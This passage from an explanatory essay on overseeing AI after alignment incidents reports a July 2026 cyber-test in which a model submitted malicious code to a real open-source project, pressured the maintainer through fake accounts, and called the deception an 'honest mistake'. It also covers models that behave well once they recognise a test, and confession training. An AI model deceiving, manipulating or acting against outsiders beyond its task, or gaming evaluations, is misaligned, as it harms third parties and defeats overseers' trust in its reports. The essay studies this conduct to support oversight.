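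Without the special training, the model always denied having a secret objective. It gave the same answer when it had none, so its denials were cheap talk. After the training, it nearly always confessed when it had a secret objective, and it falsely confessed in at most 1% of cases. The researchers summarise this with the F1 score, which combines two measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

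Precision is the share of confessions that are true, and recall is the share of secret objectives that the model confesses to. The score rose from 0 to 0.98. If 1% of the models without a secret objective falsely confess, a score of 0.98 implies a recall of about 97%.

With those rates, if 5% of models have a secret objective, a confession raises the chance that a particular model has one to about 84%, and a denial lowers it to about 0.2%. A denial from the untrained model would leave it at 5%.

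The model revealed more, and denied or refused less, when the interview began with a multiple-choice question than when the questions were open-ended from the start. Depending on the task, the interviews recovered between 28% and 100% of the details of the secret objective.

The objectives were also in the model's instructions, so it only had to report something it had read. A model that picked up a goal during training might not be able to describe it, even if it answered honestly.

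Learning to confess did not make the model behave better either. Li and colleagues found no significant change in how often it achieved its secret objective or avoided detection by a monitor. Even after fully confessing to a traveller, the booking agent would probably keep buying the expensive tickets until somebody changed its instructions.

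## What do the findings imply for overseeing an AI after an alignment incident?

An overseer should give little weight to an AI system's own account of its misconduct. Good behaviour in later tests may also be weaker evidence of a fix than it seems, because a system that recognises a test can behave well in it even if nobody has fixed the problem. Both difficulties arose after an alignment incident in July 2026, in which a model acted against the intentions of its developer and testers and tried to deceive a real person.

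### The July 2026 incident

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what advanced models could do in a cyberattack. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, concerns a challenge in which models had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models. To see the most the models could do, AISI gave them internet access and switched off their developers' filters against dangerous behaviour.

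In 10 of the runs, a model acted against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

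Mythos 5 also tried to repair trust. When a reviewer pointed out problems in the code, it called them an "honest mistake" and appeared to correct them while trying to add the malicious code again, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The model passed off an integrity violation as a competence violation without being scripted to do so. The robot Echo used much the same excuse when it claimed to have hit the wrong button, but researchers had written its lines.

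The excuse failed because people looked at the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious had opened it in a secure, isolated environment. Like the students who saw the correct answers in Jones and colleagues' experiments, the reviewers had evidence besides what the model told them.

### How AISI and Anthropic responded

AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour. Before publishing its report a week later, AISI told GitHub, which hosts the project, about the incident. They worked together to remove what the model had left behind and notify the users it had contacted.

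AISI described the conduct as "potentially deceptive" and accepted part of the blame. It had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models became more capable, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It had also misconfigured some of the instructions, which made the task seem impossible within the rules. But the misconfiguration doesn't fully explain the misbehavior, because some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

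Anthropic's first statement focused more on testing than on its model. The company said the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about evaluating capable agents safely (quoted in Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

Anthropic was blunter on 23 October, when it and AISI published separate analyses. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes the company as calling the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

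AISI promised tighter controls on internet access, monitoring that can flag or block actions during a test, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It also began searching its older tests for similar behaviour, and had scanned about 40,000 transcripts by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic noted that by October AISI no longer enabled internet access by default in its cyber tests.

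These changes make the tests safer without making Mythos 5 more honest, so someone who read only about AISI's new safeguards might wrongly think the problem had been solved.

### A lie or a mistake?

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 described the people it targeted as simulated characters in the exercise. If that was an innocent error, the incident looks more like a competence violation.

In AISI's October report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying the incident without a real internet connection. They added up to 16 clarifications to the summary that the model used to keep track of its earlier work. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the model was on the real internet. The researchers then either let the model carry on or asked it about the situation.

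With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that continuing the attack would do harm and was outside the task. Yet even with 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

The researchers also identified 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 treated signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence of a staged character, although many human programmers use such tools. Carelessness alone would presumably have also produced some invalid arguments that the maintainer was real.

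Lack of ability is a poor explanation too, because Mythos 5 gave invalid arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models. Järviniemi and colleagues call the behaviour "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue with the task. They suspect that training favoured this behaviour, but their evidence is indirect because they lacked information about how Anthropic trained the model.

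The finding doesn't show what, if anything, Mythos 5 believed. An overseer doesn't need to know this, because she needs to predict whether the errors will happen again. Random errors may do little harm the next time, but errors that always favour finishing the task will recur whenever honesty conflicts with that goal.

Questioning Mythos 5 about the attack would not have helped her, because the model could have given the right moral judgement and then continued anyway.

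### Better behaviour and more suspicion

Järviniemi and colleagues also gave eight models 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, running each challenge several times. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and what reason it mainly gave in its written reasoning when it held back:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
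| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Mythos 5.1, the direct successor to Mythos 5, made the attempt in about one run in 300. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to such improvements, while AISI says the newer models may have been cautious because they recognised the test.

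Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of the runs whose reasoning the researchers examined, and the newer Anthropic models raised it much more often. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

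The reasons in the table give Anthropic's explanation some support, because the newer Claude models mostly held back on the grounds that an attack was harmful or outside the task. But a model that suspects its alignment is being tested has a strong incentive to write down those reasons. GPT-5.5 shows that even a score of zero can mislead, since it held back mainly because of practical obstacles and might act differently without them.

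A model that suspects its surroundings are simulated can also look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of its runs that its tool results were made up. If it thought nobody could get hurt, its 32% rate may overstate what it would do to real people. But Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model says its surroundings are simulated, because Mythos 5 said a real maintainer was simulated.

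### How many good tests make up for one lie?

In the earlier worked example, about ten verified honest reports brought suspicion back to 5% after one proven lie. That calculation assumed that a deceptive machine lies in 30% of its reports, whether or not it expects a check, and that an honest machine lies in 1%.

Now suppose that the deceptive machine lies only 2% of the time when it suspects a test. Each honest act in such a test multiplies the odds of deception by 0.98/0.99, so it barely changes them. The original lie multiplied the odds by 30, and the number of honest acts needed to cancel it is

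ln 30 / ln(0.99 / 0.98) ≈ 335

A machine might suspect a test in only some of the checks. If it does so in a share s of them, its average rate of lying when somebody is checking is 0.02s + 0.30(1 − s), which gives these results:

| Share of checks in which the machine suspects a test | Honest acts needed to undo one lie |
|---|---|
| 0% | About 10 |
| 50% | About 21 |
| 96% | About 157 |
| 100% | About 335 |

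The row for 96% is only an illustration. AISI's figure counts how often the model considered that it might be in a test, not how often it acted on that thought. An honest model may notice a test too, so the figure isn't evidence that Mythos 5.2 is deceptive, but it means that a good result from a model like this needs other support.

The calculation also assumes that each honest act is independent evidence, but an overseer would learn much less from running the same scenario 335 times than from running 335 different ones.

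Evaluation awareness would matter less if a model were equally suspicious everywhere, because its caution would then protect ordinary users too. But some evidence suggests that suspicion is much rarer in real work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that one of the company's models showed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76% of internal use. That figure covers a different model and a slightly different suspicion, so it isn't directly comparable with the 96%.

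In the worked example, one honest act that the system believes is real work provides about as much evidence as 34 honest acts in a test it has recognised. An overseer who can verify what a system did in ordinary use therefore has much better evidence than a long list of passed tests would provide.

### Three ways to get the response wrong

The trust experiments suggest several mistakes that overseers could make after an incident like this one. These are inferences, because the experiments had volunteers judge robots and chatbots, usually after an innocent error.

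Overseers may forgive too easily if somebody describes a lie as a glitch. Replies that suggested an error restored trust better than replies that admitted deception in the simulated drive to hospital, and better than replies that admitted a choice in the virtual military missions. In the AISI case, "misconfigured instructions" could have the same effect. The phrase is accurate, but an overseer who heard only that would correct the instructions and put the same model back into use. If she heard "a severe form of dishonesty", she would ask which of the model's other statements were untrue.

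Overseers may also punish candour. If admitting a lie reduces trust more than leaving it unexplained, a developer that publishes a frank account may be trusted less than one that says little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers each have ten incidents a year. One searches thoroughly, finds eight and publishes them all, while the other finds two and publishes both. A customer who compares the number of published incidents will choose the second developer, even though it knows less about its own models.

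This could discourage companies from looking for incidents as well as from publishing them. It is fairer to judge the number of incidents a company reports against how thoroughly it searched for them. Regulators and customers could also penalise concealment more heavily than the incident itself. The students in Kim and colleagues' study did something similar when they became much less willing to hire an accountant whose denial had turned out to be false.

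The same reasoning applies to a model that confesses its own misconduct. Its developers have to correct the behaviour and check that the correction doesn't make the model less honest about its conduct.

An organisation can err by abandoning a useful system as well as by forgiving one too easily. Järviniemi and colleagues studied only cybersecurity challenges, and they warn that their results may not apply elsewhere. An organisation might reasonably stop Mythos 5 from working unsupervised on the open internet but still let it look for flaws in the organisation's own code, where engineers can confirm each finding. If the model saves 20 hours a week and checking its findings takes five, the organisation gains 15 hours without trusting it much.

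### Lowering trust on purpose

Most of the research is about how to raise trust after a violation, but after a serious deception many users may still trust the system too much. Some will not have heard about the deception or will have heard only the excuse for it.

*Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (de Visser, Peeters and colleagues, 2020) recommends repairing trust when people trust a robot too little and "dampening" it when they trust the robot too much. Both aim for calibrated trust, so a message that makes people more wary can be a success.

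Before any error came to light, the drone in Kox and colleagues' 2022 experiments stated how certain it was. After a deception, a developer could similarly tell all its users what kind of task the model was doing when it deceived someone, and which of the model's reports they should now check.

A vague warning would probably achieve little. Jones and colleagues gave their participants a vague warning, and those without feedback still followed the unhelpful adviser. A warning with instructions on what to check and how gives users a way to get that feedback themselves.

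De Visser and colleagues also propose that partners build up "relationship equity", a store of goodwill that affects how the relationship fares later. This goodwill helps when a reliable robot makes an occasional mistake, but it is dangerous when a system deceives people only once the stakes are high, because months of good service will have made them more willing to accept its excuse.

De Visser and colleagues offer a theory and a research agenda, so their paper can't show how far to lower trust after a lie. A company that dampens trust by warning its users may also lose some of them to a competitor that doesn't. An outside body such as AISI has less to lose by issuing the warning.

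### The model, its successor and the company

After the AISI incident, an overseer had to judge Mythos 5, the models that followed it and Anthropic separately, whereas when a person lies, it is clear whom to distrust.

Every copy of Mythos 5 shares the same training, so what one copy did is evidence about all of them. A customer's own copy having behaved well is therefore little reassurance. Mythos 5 took no unsanctioned action against anyone outside the test in 34 of AISI's 43 runs, but it did in the other nine.

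A successor is harder to judge because it may or may not have inherited the fault. Suppose an overseer puts the chance that the old model is deceptive at 61%, as in the worked example after one proven lie, and would put an unrelated new model at 5%. If h is the chance that the successor carries over whatever the old model had, her suspicion of the successor should be

0.61h + 0.05(1 − h)

With h at 50%, her suspicion is 33%. If outsiders confirm that the developer found and removed the cause, and h falls to 10%, her suspicion falls to about 11%. A new version number alone does not change h.

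Confirming such a change would require access to the training process. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded convenient conclusions, and recommend that researchers with detailed knowledge of the training investigate. Outsiders without that access can observe that a successor behaves differently in tests, but they can't tell whether the original cause is gone.

Trust in Anthropic affects how much weight its assurances deserve. Before the incident, the company had rated Mythos 5 as about as well aligned as Opus 4.8. In AISI's later challenges, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 8%. The real gap may be smaller, because Opus 4.8 ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs. Even so, the general rating was little help in predicting how Mythos 5 would behave in this setting.

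Outside tests have gaps too. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four earlier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case. The result is reassuring about sabotage in coding work, but it is little evidence of how a model will treat strangers on the internet when it is stuck on a difficult task.

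Outside scrutiny can correct a company's account of an incident even while the company is still preparing for the review, as happened with some separate incidents at Anthropic. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The company found a fourth while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the correction.

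Other evidence about the company is less encouraging. The journalist Paul Jones reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026) that the company gave only American testers access to Mythos 5.1 before releasing it, the first time it had bypassed AISI. This happened about a month after AISI disclosed the incident. Anthropic was offering the model only to organisations in the United States at the time, which may explain the decision. But it meant that AISI, which had uncovered the problem, could not check the successor before its release. AISI did include Mythos 5.1 in its October report.

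AISI isn't a neutral judge of the July incident either, because it designed the test that went wrong. It also worked closely with Anthropic during the investigation, although the two published separate conclusions. Järviniemi and colleagues report that AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review, which could cover AISI's role as well as the model's.

The strongest case for restoring trust would combine a verified change to whatever caused the incident, good results from outside testers, and a checked record in real work. Each covers a weakness in the others, since a change to training may not work, a model may recognise the tests, and ordinary work may never put it under enough pressure to reveal the fault. The overseer can also restore trust one kind of task at a time, starting with tasks where a lie would be easy to catch and would do little damage.

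### Would professionals do better?

One serious objection to all these inferences is that students and online volunteers aren't professional overseers. A professional may have training, written procedures, records of what the system did and colleagues who can disagree with her. She might ignore an apology that works well on a volunteer in a 20-minute game.

The drone's apology did not detectably sway the soldiers, which is a hint of this. But they were judging a faulty camera in a video, and their job wasn't to oversee AI.

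*LH-DECEPTION* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated a supervisor overseeing a long project. One language model worked through 14 linked consulting tasks, with setbacks such as missing data, while another reviewed each attempt and updated a trust score from −1 to 1. A separate auditor model then read the whole record and marked the deceptions. Across 11 models, deception was associated with lower trust from the supervisor, even when the work looked good.

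Some of these deceptions became visible only over several tasks, so human overseers have good reason to review long records as well as single reports. However, the supervisor was itself a language model, so the study can't show how a human manager would react. The setbacks may also have made the work worse, which could have lowered the supervisor's trust even if it noticed no deception.

AISI's conduct is more direct evidence about professionals, though it is only one case. Its staff test dangerous models, yet they trusted the ones in this incident too much. AISI says it gave the agents no instruction to avoid manipulating people because it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed one. Once the alarm went off, the same staff stopped the tests within an hour, then disclosed the incident and published their own mistakes.

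The normal open-source practice of reviewing code before accepting it also protected the project, because the maintainer did not have to decide whether the fake accounts were sincere or the mistake was honest. AISI warns that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome, and only narrowly.
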